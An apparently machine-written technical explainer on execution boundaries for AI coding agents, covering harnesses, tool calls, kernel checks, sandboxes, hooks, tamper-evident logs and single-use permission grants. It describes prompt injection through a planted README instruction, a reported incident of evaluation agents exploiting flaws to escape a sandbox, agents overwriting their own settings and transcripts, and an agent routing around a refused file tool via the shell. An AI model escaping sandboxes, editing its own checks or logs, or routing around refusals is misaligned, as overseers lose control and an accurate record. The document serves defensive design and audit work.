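# Execution boundaries for AI agents and the recording of attempted actions

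## From model output to an operation on a computer

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. Coding agents, for example, edit files, run tests and install packages on a developer's machine. The model's text passes through several layers of ordinary software before it results in a deleted file or a sent email, and at some of these layers a program or a person can still stop the operation. Such a point is an execution boundary. It is also a useful place to record what the agent submits, because the record can include operations that failed or were refused as well as those that succeeded. Developers and evaluators use these records to work out what an agent tried to do and what it changed, though how much they can determine depends on which layer produced the record.

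### Agents, harnesses and tools

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) describes a language model as a function from a sequence of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no lasting state. The model therefore changes nothing by itself. It becomes an agent when combined with a harness, the program around the model that parses its output, runs its tool calls and feeds back the results. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, Claude is the model, and the harness supplies file access, command execution, permission checks and the loop itself. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating "an agent" always means evaluating a harness and a model working together. The same model may well behave differently in another harness.

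*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either answers the user or requests a tool call, giving the tool's name and arguments in a structured format. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. One turn of the conversation can contain hundreds of tool calls.

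Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract in which the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer specifies the available operations and the form of their inputs. The model receives this specification and, later, the result, but never the code that carries out the operation. For most tools, the developer's application runs that code. For a few, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run it and usually finish the operation before the developer's application receives any trace of it, so a request does not always pass through the application before it is executed.

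A harness does not need to contain the code of every tool it offers. A tool server is a separate program, on the same machine or a distant one, that makes tools available to harnesses over a fixed protocol. The usual protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). When the project released its current version in July, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) defines the message `tools/list`, which a client sends to get a server's list of tools, and `tools/call`, which it sends to call one of them. The page recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call, and the protocol prescribes no particular way of involving the user. The current version has no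 sessions, so a server that needs to connect one call with the next has to hand out an identifier and rely on the model to pass it back.

### The operating system underneath

Most tools that act on a computer do so through its operating system. To delete a file or open a network connection, a process (a running program) must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel carries out or refuses the request and returns a value to the process. It bases some of these decisions on file permissions, which are rules attached to each file and folder about which user accounts may read, change or execute it. A shell is a program that takes a line of text as a command and starts other programs accordingly.

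A process normally acts under the user account that started it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that coding agents run commands with the same permissions as their user. To the kernel, a deletion the agent requested looks the same as one the developer typed. Li and colleagues write that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether it follows the user's wishes or some text the model happened to read.

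The second possibility is called prompt injection, an attack in which someone places instructions in text that the model will read, so that the model may act on them as if they were legitimate. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, separates the direct form, where the attacker writes to the model, from the indirect form, where the instructions are in a web page, an email or a document that the agent retrieves. In one scenario, a coding assistant with a shell tool sets up a project whose README file, the introductory note that comes with most software, contains a planted instruction to download and run a program. The resulting tool call looks like any other, because its fields hold a name and some arguments but don't show whose instruction led to it. Dehghantanha therefore treats the model as an untrusted generator of code, whose output needs checking before anything executes it.

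A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what the processes inside it can reach, for instance to one folder and no network. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. The restrictions can also fail. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes an incident of July 2026 in which agents in an OpenAI evaluation had no direct internet access but could use a service for fetching software packages. The agents used previously unknown flaws in that service and elsewhere to reach the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

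### One cleanup request, followed to the end

The following case is invented and the system calls are simplified, but each stage matches what happens on an ordinary Linux machine. A developer asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder. The folder contains a script, `cleanup.sh`, which the README describes as removing temporary files. The agent has read the README but not the script. The script actually deletes any files it receives as arguments, then sends a remote storage service a request to delete its backup copies of them.

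The model's output contains one tool call:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "shell",
  "input": {
    "command": "./cleanup.sh */*.tmp",
    "workdir": "/home/dana/project",
    "timeout_ms": 60000
  }
}
```

The outer fields are those in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, and the arguments resemble those of the Codex shell tool. So far this is only text. The harness parses it, finds a tool named `shell` in its list, and extracts the identifier and the arguments. If an argument were missing, the harness could return an error without running anything, and the model would typically correct the call and try again. The harness may also show the command to the developer and wait for approval. A developer who approves it has seen one line that doesn't include the file names or the remote service.

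The harness now starts a shell and passes it the command. Before running anything, the shell expands the pattern `*/*.tmp`, which stands for every file ending in `.tmp` one folder down. It looks through the folders and puts the matching paths in the pattern's place:

```text
./cleanup.sh cache/a.tmp cache/b.tmp cache/c.tmp shared/d.tmp
```

The model did not write this line, and the tool call does not contain it. The same call could have produced a different line a minute later if another program had added or removed a file in the meantime.

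The shell then starts a second shell to interpret the script. The second shell starts `rm`, the standard program for deleting files, and when `rm` has finished, it starts a small program that sends requests over the web. One tool call therefore produces four processes, or three with shells that replace themselves with the last program they run instead of starting another. All of them run under the developer's account, but the harness started only the first. NVIDIA stresses that application-level checks can inspect a tool call and its arguments beforehand, but the application can't monitor what happens in a subprocess once control passes to it.

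The operations themselves are system calls, and these are the ones that matter here:

| Process | System call | Return value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm` | `unlink`, `cache/a.tmp` | 0 | The kernel removed the file |
| `rm` | `unlink`, `cache/b.tmp` | 0 | The kernel removed the file |
| `rm` | `unlink`, `cache/c.tmp` | 0 | The kernel removed the file |
| `rm` | `unlink`, `shared/d.tmp` | −1, `EACCES` | The kernel refused: permission denied |
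| Web client | `connect`, storage service | 0 | A connection is open |
| Web client | `send`, 240 bytes | 240 | The kernel accepted the bytes for sending |
| Web client | `poll`, limit of 10 seconds | 0 | No reply arrived in time |

On Linux, deleting a file changes the folder that lists it, so the kernel checks whether the account may write to the folder `shared`, regardless of the file's own permissions. The kernel refused the deletion because `shared` belongs to another account, and the developer's account may look inside it but not change it.

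The outcome of the request to the storage service is less clear. A return value of 240 from `send` means that the local kernel has accepted 240 bytes, not that another machine has received them. The kernel passes them to the network hardware, and once they are sent, nothing on the developer's machine can recall them. The client then waits ten seconds and gives up. The request may have been lost, or the service may have received it and crashed. The service may also have deleted the backups and sent a confirmation that never arrived, or it may delete them after the client has stopped waiting. These cases all look the same from the developer's machine.

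One tool call has become a series of operations. Three deletions succeeded, the kernel blocked a fourth, and it is unknown whether the backups still exist.

### What comes back to the model

An effect, in the sense that matters here, is a change of state or a disclosure of information outside the model that an operation caused. The three missing files are effects. The model has no direct view of them. It receives what the harness returns, which in this case is the text that the programs printed:

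```text
rm: cannot remove 'shared/d.tmp': Permission denied
request timed out after 10 seconds
```

By default, `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds. The three deletions, the only changes that certainly took place, are therefore missing from the result, and the model has to infer them from the lack of an error message about them. The exit status, a number that a program returns when it ends, doesn't reflect the failure of `rm`, because a script ordinarily returns the status of its last command, here the web client. The result format in Anthropic's documentation has an optional field, `is_error`, for calls that ended in an error. The harness has to decide whether this call did, and either value would describe the outcome poorly.

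The model could easily have received less. If the script's author had sent error messages to a log file, the refusal would also have been missing from the result. Codex also shortens long conversations. Bolin describes how the harness replaces the history, once it passes a certain length, with a smaller list of items meant to represent it. An error message that the model once received may not survive in its original wording. Tool servers can also withhold errors from the model. MCP distinguishes between errors that occur while a tool is running and errors in the request itself, such as naming an unknown tool. According to the developer guide, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the second kind is one "the model never sees". The specification lets clients pass such errors on, so whether a model receives notice of a faulty request can depend on how the client was written.

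For the same reason, the agent's closing message is weak evidence about effects. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the cleanup case, the agent might report that it has removed the temporary files. That report would be wrong about one file and would not mention the backups, which the agent may never have known were at risk.

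The example leaves three questions open. The first is where the decision became an operation. Lee and Lee define the execution boundary as the line between "the model decided to do this" and "this happened", but the cleanup passed several points that could be that line: the harness accepted the call, the shell started the script, the kernel received each `unlink`, and the request left the machine. The second question is what counts as trying. One could say that the agent tried to run a script once, or that it tried to delete four files. It is unclear whether it tried to delete the backups at all, because its tool call mentioned neither them nor the service that held them. The third question is what a record of an attempt proves about what happened, since a request that did nothing and one that destroyed the backups could have identical entries.

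## What makes a point on the path an execution boundary

A point on the path from model output to the outside world counts as an execution boundary only if an operation reaches it before taking effect and a refusal there stops the operation from going further along that path. An operation that isn't refused passes to the next layer, where it may still fail or meet another check. An approval dialogue that waits for an answer qualifies, but a status line showing that a command is already running does not, nor does a log that the harness writes afterwards.

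By this definition the cleanup request crossed at least five boundaries, with different information available at each:

| Boundary | What arrives there | What a refusal can still prevent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool dispatch, in the harness | `./cleanup.sh */*.tmp`, with the conversation that led to it | Everything | The file names, the script's behaviour, the remote service |
| Process start | The expanded command line, then the start of `rm` and of the web client | The whole script, or one of the two programs | What each program will do once it runs |
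| System call | Each file path and network address, one at a time | One deletion or one connection | The user's request and the reason for the operation |
| Network exit | The destination, and the content if the traffic is readable | The request to the storage service | The local deletions, which are already over |
| Acceptance by the service | The request and the account that sent it | The deletion of the backups | Events on the developer's machine |

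The developer could have protected the backups at tool dispatch, but only by refusing the script without seeing its contents. At process start, a rule against web clients would have stopped the request but not the deletions. The storage service could require a second confirmation before deleting any backup, no matter who requests it. Its operator knows the most about the backups but the least about the agent. The developer usually can't configure that check or read its records.

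The effectiveness of a check at tool dispatch depends on the tool. A call to an email tool names the recipient in an argument, whereas a shell command can do almost anything the user can. *Tether* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, notes that earlier monitors assume structured calls with known meanings and explicit targets. Its monitor traces system calls, sends outbound requests through a local proxy, and infers from both whether a command amounted to a read, a copy or an upload. *Kairos* (2026) likewise places its monitor at the host's input and output layer, because a monitor at tool dispatch receives only the actions that an agent declares. However, a monitor at the host layer has less context for judging whether an effect is legitimate. That often depends on where the data came from, which the *Kairos* monitor can only approximate, and on what the user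 intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance.

### One boundary or several

Lee and Lee treat the execution boundary as a single line and call it "the only place enforcement is possible". Other recent work also draws one line, though not always in the same place. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) puts it after an agent produces an action and before the action reaches a graphical interface, a tool or the operating system. *Faramesh* (2026) converts a proposal into a standard form and puts the boundary between that form and its execution. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) places it, more loosely, where internal decisions become real actions. A designer has to put a check somewhere, and a single line keeps the design clear, but later points can also stop an action. In the cleanup case, the harness let the call through and the kernel still refused to delete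 `shared/d.tmp`.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary more carefully, as the last point of control, within a stated scope, at which someone or something can still deny an action before it has an outside effect. The scope consists of declared kinds of action and declared paths, and whether every path to an effect crosses the boundary depends on the installation. This qualification matters because a check that covers one path may be irrelevant to another.

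"Last" is harder to apply. For the local files, the last point is the kernel, and for the backups it is a storage service that the developer doesn't control. If the service added a confirmation step, the developer's network proxy would no longer be the last point, even though it would work as before. It seems better to allow several boundaries and to state which operations and paths each one covers.

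### What is visible and what is still preventable

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) orders existing defences by when they decide whether an effect may become durable or visible to others. This ordering is useful even without the paper's own system, which groups the steps of a task into a transaction and checks them together.

The earliest defences act before the agent plans. Developers train the model to prioritise some instructions over others, or filter injected instructions out of the text it will read. Every harmful effect is still preventable at this stage, but these defences work only on text. They aren't execution boundaries in the sense used here because there is no operation yet to stop.

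At tool dispatch, allowlists, argument checks and permission prompts apply to a concrete call. During execution, a sandbox handles access to real files and addresses, but it may refuse a task's fourth operation after the first three have taken effect. Before release, a filter inspects an outgoing message or final answer. It can catch an unaltered password but will often miss one that the agent has encoded or worked into a summary. Recovery and audit come after the effect. They can draw on the fullest account of what happened and restore a file from a snapshot, but they can't take back a message that its recipient has read.

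Chen and colleagues also give a general reason why no placement suffices by itself. Let *H* be everything that has happened in a task, and let π(*H*) be the part of it available to a given check. Suppose *H* should end in a permitted effect and another history, *H′*, in a forbidden one, but π(*H*) = π(*H′*). The check has the same input in both cases, so it cannot reliably tell them apart and will refuse something legitimate or allow something forbidden, whatever rule it applies. For example, an agent might send a colleague the same sales figure in two tasks, having taken it from a press release in one and from a confidential draft in the other. A filter that receives only the message cannot reliably tell these cases apart.

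Across the five placements, later checks have more evidence about what the programs actually do, but they can have less about why. For example, the kernel receives a path and an account, but not the user's request, which is available in the harness.

### Anderson's criteria for a reliable check

The standard test of whether a boundary is reliable goes back to James P. Anderson's 1972 work for the US Air Force, which dealt with a hostile user able to write and run programs on a shared computer. Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks programs' access to data, devices or other programs, and set three requirements. The monitor must run on every access, the programs it checks must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Any programs that an administrator exempts from the checks become part of the security mechanism,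 so they must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.

Applied to four common controls on agents, the criteria give roughly these results:

| Control | Runs on every access | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | No | No | No |
| Approval dialogue | Only for calls that trigger it | In part | The program, but not the person |
| Check inside one tool | Only for that tool | If the agent cannot change the harness | Usually |
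| Kernel sandbox | For the processes inside it | Barring flaws in the kernel | The policy, but not a large kernel |

Li and colleagues find that a rule in the prompt, such as one telling the model to stay inside the project folder, fails all three criteria. The model may not follow the rule, untrusted text in the same input can override it, and nobody can verify in advance how a neural network will apply it. Such a rule may still make unwanted actions rarer, which is a reason to write one but not to rely on it as a boundary.

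An approval dialogue is part of the harness, so the model cannot simply answer in the user's place, but the dialogue covers only the calls for which the harness requests approval. OpenAI's Codex documentation separates the sandbox, which sets technical limits, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask before crossing them. The approval step is therefore a boundary itself, and an approval can also let the agent past the sandbox's limits. For calls to connected apps, part of the policy relies on labels, and OpenAI always requires approval if the tool labels the call as destructive. That particular rule does not take effect if the tool's author left the label out. Lee and Lee model the human approver as honest but short of attention and prone to error under load, which seems fair when one person has to approve many commands.

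Checks inside a tool or in front of a tool server can be small and predictable. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents one called ARM, which sits between a model client and an MCP server, and claims all three properties for it: every tool request passes through ARM, ARM runs in a separate process, and its rules have fixed meanings that a developer can test one layer at a time. The first claim holds only if the deployment leaves no other route to the tools. If the agent also had a shell outside ARM, ARM could check every request it received and still miss a file write made through the shell.

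A kernel sandbox restricts processes instead of tools. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the operating system enforces file and network limits on each Bash command and its child processes, so the same limits would have applied to all four processes of the cleanup. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's per-command sandbox does not cover the built-in tools, MCP servers or hooks (code that the harness runs at fixed points), and that a user who wants to include them has to run all of Claude Code in a sandbox. By Anderson's reasoning, an MCP server left outside the sandbox is part of the security mechanism, whether or not anyone has examined it.

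Li and colleagues grade host sandboxes as meeting all three criteria. They count a defence as verifiable if someone can check its policy in advance. Anderson's stricter standard requires a complete analysis of the mechanism. A general-purpose kernel such as Linux is far too large for that, although researchers have done it for seL4, a small kernel. The criteria don't cover whether the policy itself is sensible. For example, a sandbox that allows writes to the project folder will also allow an agent to delete everything in it.

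### Where three coding agents enforce their limits

Documentation often doesn't make clear whether a limit is in the prompt, a tool or the kernel. Li and colleagues tested this on three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each run began in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes, with no route to the internet. The researchers fixed the version of each program, tested its permission modes separately, and connected all three to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. The Claude Code results are therefore for Anthropic's harness running an OpenAI model.

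The researchers used two kinds of run for these tests. In a scripted run, a fixed script replaces the model and issues the program's own tool calls, which shows whether the harness blocks an operation regardless of what a model would choose. In a real-model run, the model decides what to do, and they repeated each of these tests five times.

They judged the outcome by the container's state rather than the tools' reports, which mattered because one tool had printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had blocked. They also counted a block only after confirming that the agent had attempted the action. In an early version of another test, a check for leftover web content had passed only because no content had arrived.

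In the file-write experiment, each agent was asked to write a harmless marker file outside its workspace, the folder assigned to it. In bypass mode, which drops the usual permission checks, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused, even when the path was indirect, while the file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI allowed the write. In their default and edits modes, Codex CLI stopped the write with a kernel sandbox and Claude Code stopped it with an approval prompt. A shell command in bypass mode reached the forbidden path under all three programs, including Gemini CLI, whose check was in the file tool and not around the process.

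In all five real-model runs, Gemini CLI's model wrote the file through the shell. In four of them, it did so after the file tool had refused, which was possible because that refusal did not apply to the shell. The task had asked for the file, so the runs are not evidence that the model wanted to evade a rule. An agent that responds to a refusal by trying another tool is doing what developers usually want when a command fails.

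The network experiment had a similar result. The agents had to fetch a page from an internal host, a machine on the private network. The built-in fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the host, and Codex CLI has no built-in fetch tool. In scripted runs, a shell command reached the host under all three. With the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached it in five of five runs and Gemini CLI's in one of five, while Claude Code's agent never tried. Claude Code's result doesn't count as a block, because the harness received no operation to refuse. All three agents used the same model, so the researchers suspect the difference comes from the system prompts, the available tools or the tools' descriptions, but they did not separate the effects of these. A limit on the process would also cover the shell. OpenAI's documentation describes such a limit for Codex. In the mode that allows writes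 to the workspace, commands have no network access by default, and rules about destinations also apply to subprocesses.

Five runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Li and colleagues use the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the underlying rate given a small sample. When all *n* runs have the same outcome, its lower bound is *n* / (*n* + 1.96²), or 0.57 for five runs. Something that happens in 60% of runs would produce five out of five about 8% of the time. By the same formula, Claude Code's zero out of five is compatible with a rate as high as 43%. The researchers therefore write that no exception occurred in five runs, rather than that the behaviour is certain. The scripted runs don't have this problem because the script makes the same call every time, so one success proves that the path is open. Like the other results, theirs apply only to the tested versions, and a vendor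 can close such a path in the next release.

### Four harder cases

Reading a file changes nothing, but it can lead to a disclosure if the file contains a secret. When an agent opens a configuration file that contains a password, the kernel's permission check is a boundary for the read. Once the check allows the read, the password enters the prompt, and if the model runs on a provider's servers, the next query sends the password there. The agent might then disclose it to other people in a message to a chat channel. A ban on sending passwords to the channel would apply only after the provider had received this one. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that reading a record, sending it to a hosted service and releasing it outside the organisation each need separate authorisation.

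In a related test by Li and colleagues, a real model had to read a secret held by another running process. Codex CLI's agent printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's agent masked the value each time. None of the harnesses prevented the read. Anthropic similarly argues that sandboxes need network limits because an agent might send out files it can read, and file limits because it might otherwise break out and gain network access.

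When an agent writes a script that another program will run at midnight, there are two operations, the write and the later start, and at least two boundaries. The kernel can refuse the write, and something can later refuse to start the script. But the midnight program may run outside the agent's sandbox and under another account, with no trace of the request that led to the script. If nobody checks the later start, the write is the last useful boundary, even though the file does nothing when it is written. Whoever sets the policy therefore has to know which locations other programs load from.

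Agents can write to some files that they later load themselves. Li and colleagues found that in all three programs, notes an agent had saved to its memory files became model input in the next session. In bypass mode each agent could also overwrite its own settings file, and Gemini CLI's agent could do so in edits mode too. Li and colleagues did not test whether the programs adopted the changed settings.

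When an agent asks a sub-agent to delete a file, the request is only text passed from one model to another. The file cannot be deleted until the sub-agent's own tool call reaches a harness and then a kernel, so the boundaries for the deletion are at those two points. How strict they are depends on what the sub-agent is allowed to do. In all 45 runs of the tests by Li and colleagues, across the three programs and three permission modes, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could, so delegation added no restriction.

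If the sub-agent runs on someone else's service, however, handing over the task discloses its contents to that service, so the handover itself has an effect. The handover may also be the last point at which the first agent's harness can stop anything. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can carry on after its parent has changed the plan, so cancelling the parent's task does not necessarily cancel the delegated work.

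An email draft saved on the agent's own disk is nearly a mere proposal, although saving it changes a file. Most drafts are stored on a mail provider's server. Chen and colleagues count an external effect as committed once the runtime dispatches it to a service, so saving a draft there is already a committed effect. It changes the mailbox and discloses the text to the provider. The boundary for disclosing the text to the recipient comes later, when the provider accepts an instruction to send. Some providers then hold the message for a few seconds so the sender can cancel, which puts one more boundary after the agent's last action. A harness that recorded a successful call to send the email would have the same entry whether or not the user cancelled in time.

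## Recording and checking tool calls before they run

The harness receives each tool call as structured data before the call runs, so code added at that point can record even calls that later fail or never run. Developers can add this code as a hook, which the harness runs, or as a proxy. A proxy is a separate program between the harness and the tools that forwards only the calls its rules permit. A hook can usually access more of the session than a proxy can. A proxy can apply one set of rules to several harnesses, but it can check and record only the calls that pass through it.

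### The path of one call

Claude Code's harness is a useful example because Anthropic documents its hooks in detail. After the model emits a call, the harness parses it and checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form. It then triggers the `PreToolUse` event, which passes the tool's name, the arguments and a call identifier to every hook the developer has registered for that tool. Each hook also receives context such as the working directory and, if a sub-agent made the call, the sub-agent's identifier. A hook may be a shell script, a web service, a tool on an MCP server or a prompt to another model.

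The hook can return one of four decisions. `allow` approves the call, `deny` blocks it and gives the model a reason, and `ask` sends it to the user. `defer` works only in non-interactive sessions and pauses the agent until another program has collected an answer. A hook can also change the call's arguments. If several hooks disagree, `deny` takes precedence, followed by `defer`, `ask` and `allow`. If a hook returns nothing, the call still goes through the harness's usual permission checks.

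Suppose the developer in the cleanup example has since added a rule that scripts may only receive files from the folder `cache`. The agent requests the same command as before, and the hook returns this:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "allow",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "Scripts may only receive files from cache/",
    "updatedInput": { "command": "./cleanup.sh cache/*.tmp" }
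  }
}
```

The harness runs the new command. If the tool succeeds, the `PostToolUse` event passes the arguments and the result to a second hook, which can log them. If the tool starts but fails, the harness triggers `PostToolUseFailure` instead, so a logger has to register for both events.

By default, Claude Code lets a tool call continue if a `PreToolUse` hook crashes, times out or exits with code 1, the conventional code for failure on Unix systems. A mistyped path in the settings file therefore disables the check, and the only sign is a notice in the transcript. From version 2.1.295, developers can set `onFailure` to `block` for hooks that run scripts or call web services. A hook that enforces a rule needs this setting, and so does one that writes a log that has to be complete, because otherwise a call can run without being logged.

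The agent must also be unable to edit its own hooks. The tests by Li and colleagues showed that it can overwrite its settings file in bypass mode, and Anthropic says Claude Code normally picks up direct edits to hooks automatically. An organisation can put important hooks in its managed settings, where user and project settings can't disable them.

### A sample record

A log could contain the following record for the changed cleanup command. The format is invented, but Claude Code's hooks can access most of the record's values under other names.

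```json
{
  "call_id": "call_07",
  "session_id": "s-4821",
  "agent_id": "main",
  "tool": "shell",
  "requested": {
    "command": "./cleanup.sh */*.tmp",
    "workdir": "/home/dana/project"
  },
  "decision": "modify",
  "reason": "Scripts may only receive files from cache/",
  "rule": "limit-script-files",
  "rule_version": 14,
  "decided_at": "2026-10-07T09:14:02.118Z",
  "run": {
    "command": "./cleanup.sh cache/*.tmp",
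    "workdir": "/home/dana/project"
  },
  "started_at": "2026-10-07T09:14:02.131Z",
  "ended_at": "2026-10-07T09:14:12.204Z",
  "result": {
    "exit_status": 1,
    "output": "request timed out after 10 seconds"
  }
}
```

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `call_id` | Connects the request, the decision and the result, which reach the log at different times |
| `session_id`, `agent_id` | Identify the conversation and the agent or sub-agent behind the call |
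| `requested` | Preserves the arguments from before any rule changed them |
| `decision`, `reason` | Distinguish a refusal from a failure and preserve the explanation |
| `rule`, `rule_version` | Let a reviewer find the rule as it stood at the time, even if someone has edited it since |
| `run` | Holds the arguments that the tool received, and stays empty if the tool never started |
| `decided_at`, `started_at`, `ended_at` | Give the order of events and the delay between the check and the start |
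| `result` | Holds what the tool returned, which may be an incomplete account of what it did |

The record needs both sets of arguments. A reviewer who saw only `run` would conclude that the agent had limited itself to the `cache` folder, and one who saw only `requested` would conclude that the script had received `shared/d.tmp`. In Claude Code, a logging hook at `PreToolUse` receives the original arguments even if another hook is about to change them, because all matching hooks run in parallel. The `PostToolUse` input contains the arguments sent to the tool. The original arguments may still differ from the model's output, because Claude Code converts relative paths to absolute ones for its file tools before any hook runs, so that a rule about a folder applies however the model wrote the path.

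Claude Code triggers a separate event just before it asks the user for permission to run a tool. Hooks for that event receive the tool's name and arguments but not the call's identifier. A logger can use the arguments to match the permission prompt to a call, but the match is ambiguous when an agent makes the same call twice.

The times should come from the harness's clock, not from anything the model wrote. In 15 runs by Li and colleagues, a tool returned a false time, and the agent accepted it in every run.

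The log also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. In the same tests, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a checking service for tool calls that signs its records and links them in a hash chain. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it almost certainly changes if the data does. If *d*ₙ is the content of record *n*, its hash is *h*ₙ = SHA-256(*d*ₙ ‖ *h*ₙ₋₁), where ‖ joins the two pieces. Altering an old record therefore breaks every later link. The chain does not show whether a record was true when the service wrote it. Someone could also remove the most recent records and leave a shorter, valid chain, and the removal would go undetected unless another system kept a copy of the latest hash.

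### Calls that a later log misses

A logger that runs only after execution has no entry for a blocked call, because there was no execution to follow. An agent that requested forty forbidden operations would leave the same log as one that requested none. In Claude Code, the events for a call depend on how far it got:

| What happened to the call | Event before | Event after |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ran and succeeded | `PreToolUse` | `PostToolUse` |
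| The tool started and failed | `PreToolUse` | `PostToolUseFailure` |
| A hook, a fixed rule or the user refused it | `PreToolUse` | None |
| Auto mode refused it | `PreToolUse` | `PermissionDenied` |
| The tool's name or the arguments were invalid | None | None |

In auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions so that the user has to approve fewer of them. Invalid tool calls trigger no hook, but the harness returns an error to the model, so they can be found in the conversation. When a user mentions a file with `@`, Claude Code by default inserts the file's text into the prompt without a tool call, so a hook that logs file reads receives nothing.

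A logger at `PreToolUse` runs before the final decision is known. Another hook may deny the call at the same time, or the user may decline it later. The most reliable place to log a decision is in the program that makes it. If that is impossible, the logger has to combine several events, and an entry without a result remains ambiguous. The user may have declined the call, the machine may have crashed partway through, or the tool may have finished but the user pressed Esc, which cancels any `PostToolUse` hooks still running.

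Databases deal with crashes by writing each planned change to a log before carrying it out. Li and colleagues recommend the same for agents, along with a way to undo reversible steps. For a tool call, this means saving the request and the decision before the tool starts, and adding the result afterwards.

### Changes between the check and the operation

A tool runs some time after its call is checked. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. An approval can become outdated during the gap if the call's arguments or the state of the system change.

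In Claude Code's auto mode, a server reviews the arguments the model wrote for a tool call, but a hook may then replace them with arguments the server hasn't reviewed. In some sessions, the harness therefore denies the changed call and lets the model request it again with the new arguments, so that the server can review them. If the model repeats those arguments exactly, the hook can still deny the call or send it to the user, but the harness discards any further changes, so the arguments that run are the ones the server reviewed.

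Changes of state are harder to catch because the call can stay the same. The developer might read `cleanup.sh` and approve the command, unaware that another agent then replaces the script a second before it starts. The approval would still match the arguments. To detect the change, the harness could store a hash of the script's contents with the approval and compare it just before the start. The script could still change in the short interval after the comparison, unless the harness runs the copy that it checked. The pattern `cache/*.tmp` has a similar weakness, since its meaning depends on which files exist when the shell expands it. Approving a list of file names would be more precise.

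Li and colleagues tested a simple case where something else edits a file after the agent has read it. In scripted runs, Claude Code's file tool refused to write based on the outdated read. The file tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the other edit, and so did a shell command under all three programs. With a real model, the other edit survived in all 99 valid runs, usually because the model read the file again or only added to it. This is reassuring about that model, but the model's behavior isn't a check, and a different model might act differently.

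Two systems in the survey by Zhou and Zhang tie an approval more closely to the operation. SUDP addresses changed arguments by binding the user's approval to a standardised description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches that description. ZTAC addresses a changed target by working out which object a request refers to before it decides, then checking at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

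These measures matter more the longer a call waits. A deferred call in Claude Code has no time limit, and the session stays on disk for 30 days by default. `PreToolUse` runs again when the session resumes, so the hook can return a different decision, but only if it checks the current state as well as the arguments, which will not have changed.

### Grants that work only once

Wu and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement in their paper of September 2026, in which each high-risk action needs its own permission that expires with use. The starting point is a complete description of the action, with nothing left to fill in later. A payment would have to name the account, the recipient and the amount. The decision is a function of explicit inputs:

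Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π)

Here *x* is the action, *I* is a trusted record of what the user asked for, and *t* is the time. *K* is a root policy, and *P* is an operational policy that may add conditions but cannot weaken those in *K*. *Ev* is the evidence, such as an approval or a balance check, and *Ctx* is any other context. The function returns a decision *d*, a reason code *r* and a derivation π, which a second program can use to check that the decision follows from the inputs. All required evidence must be valid, and evidence that is missing, expired, contradictory or of unknown status doesn't count.

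A positive decision only produces a record of the decision and its conditions. A separate component may then use that record to issue an execution grant for that one action. The grant starts as ISSUED and changes to CONSUMED when a program redeems it to perform the action. It can also become EXPIRED or REVOKED. A grant that is CONSUMED, EXPIRED or REVOKED can't be used again. If an agent changes the amount of an approved payment, the existing grant doesn't cover the new payment. If the agent repeats a payment because no confirmation arrived, the used grant can't authorise the second one.

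Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company, built a small reference version for financial transfers. It gave the specified result in 34 fixed cases and in 15 checks of grant states and altered inputs. They also ran 100 trials in which 32 attempts to redeem the same grant arrived at once, and exactly one attempt succeeded in each trial. In another 100 trials, a revocation competed with a redemption, and every trial ended in a valid state. These results show that the design can be implemented with grants held in memory, but they don't claim that it is ready for production.

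The protection assumes that the agent has no other credential or route for the same action, and that the program carrying out the action does exactly what the description contains. It also requires redeeming the grant and performing the action in one indivisible step, which is difficult when the effect occurs on another company's server. If a program marks the grant as used and crashes before sending the payment, the payment never happens. If it sends the payment first and crashes before marking the grant, a retry may pay twice. A grant also does not establish that the evidence was true or that *I* correctly captured the user's wishes.

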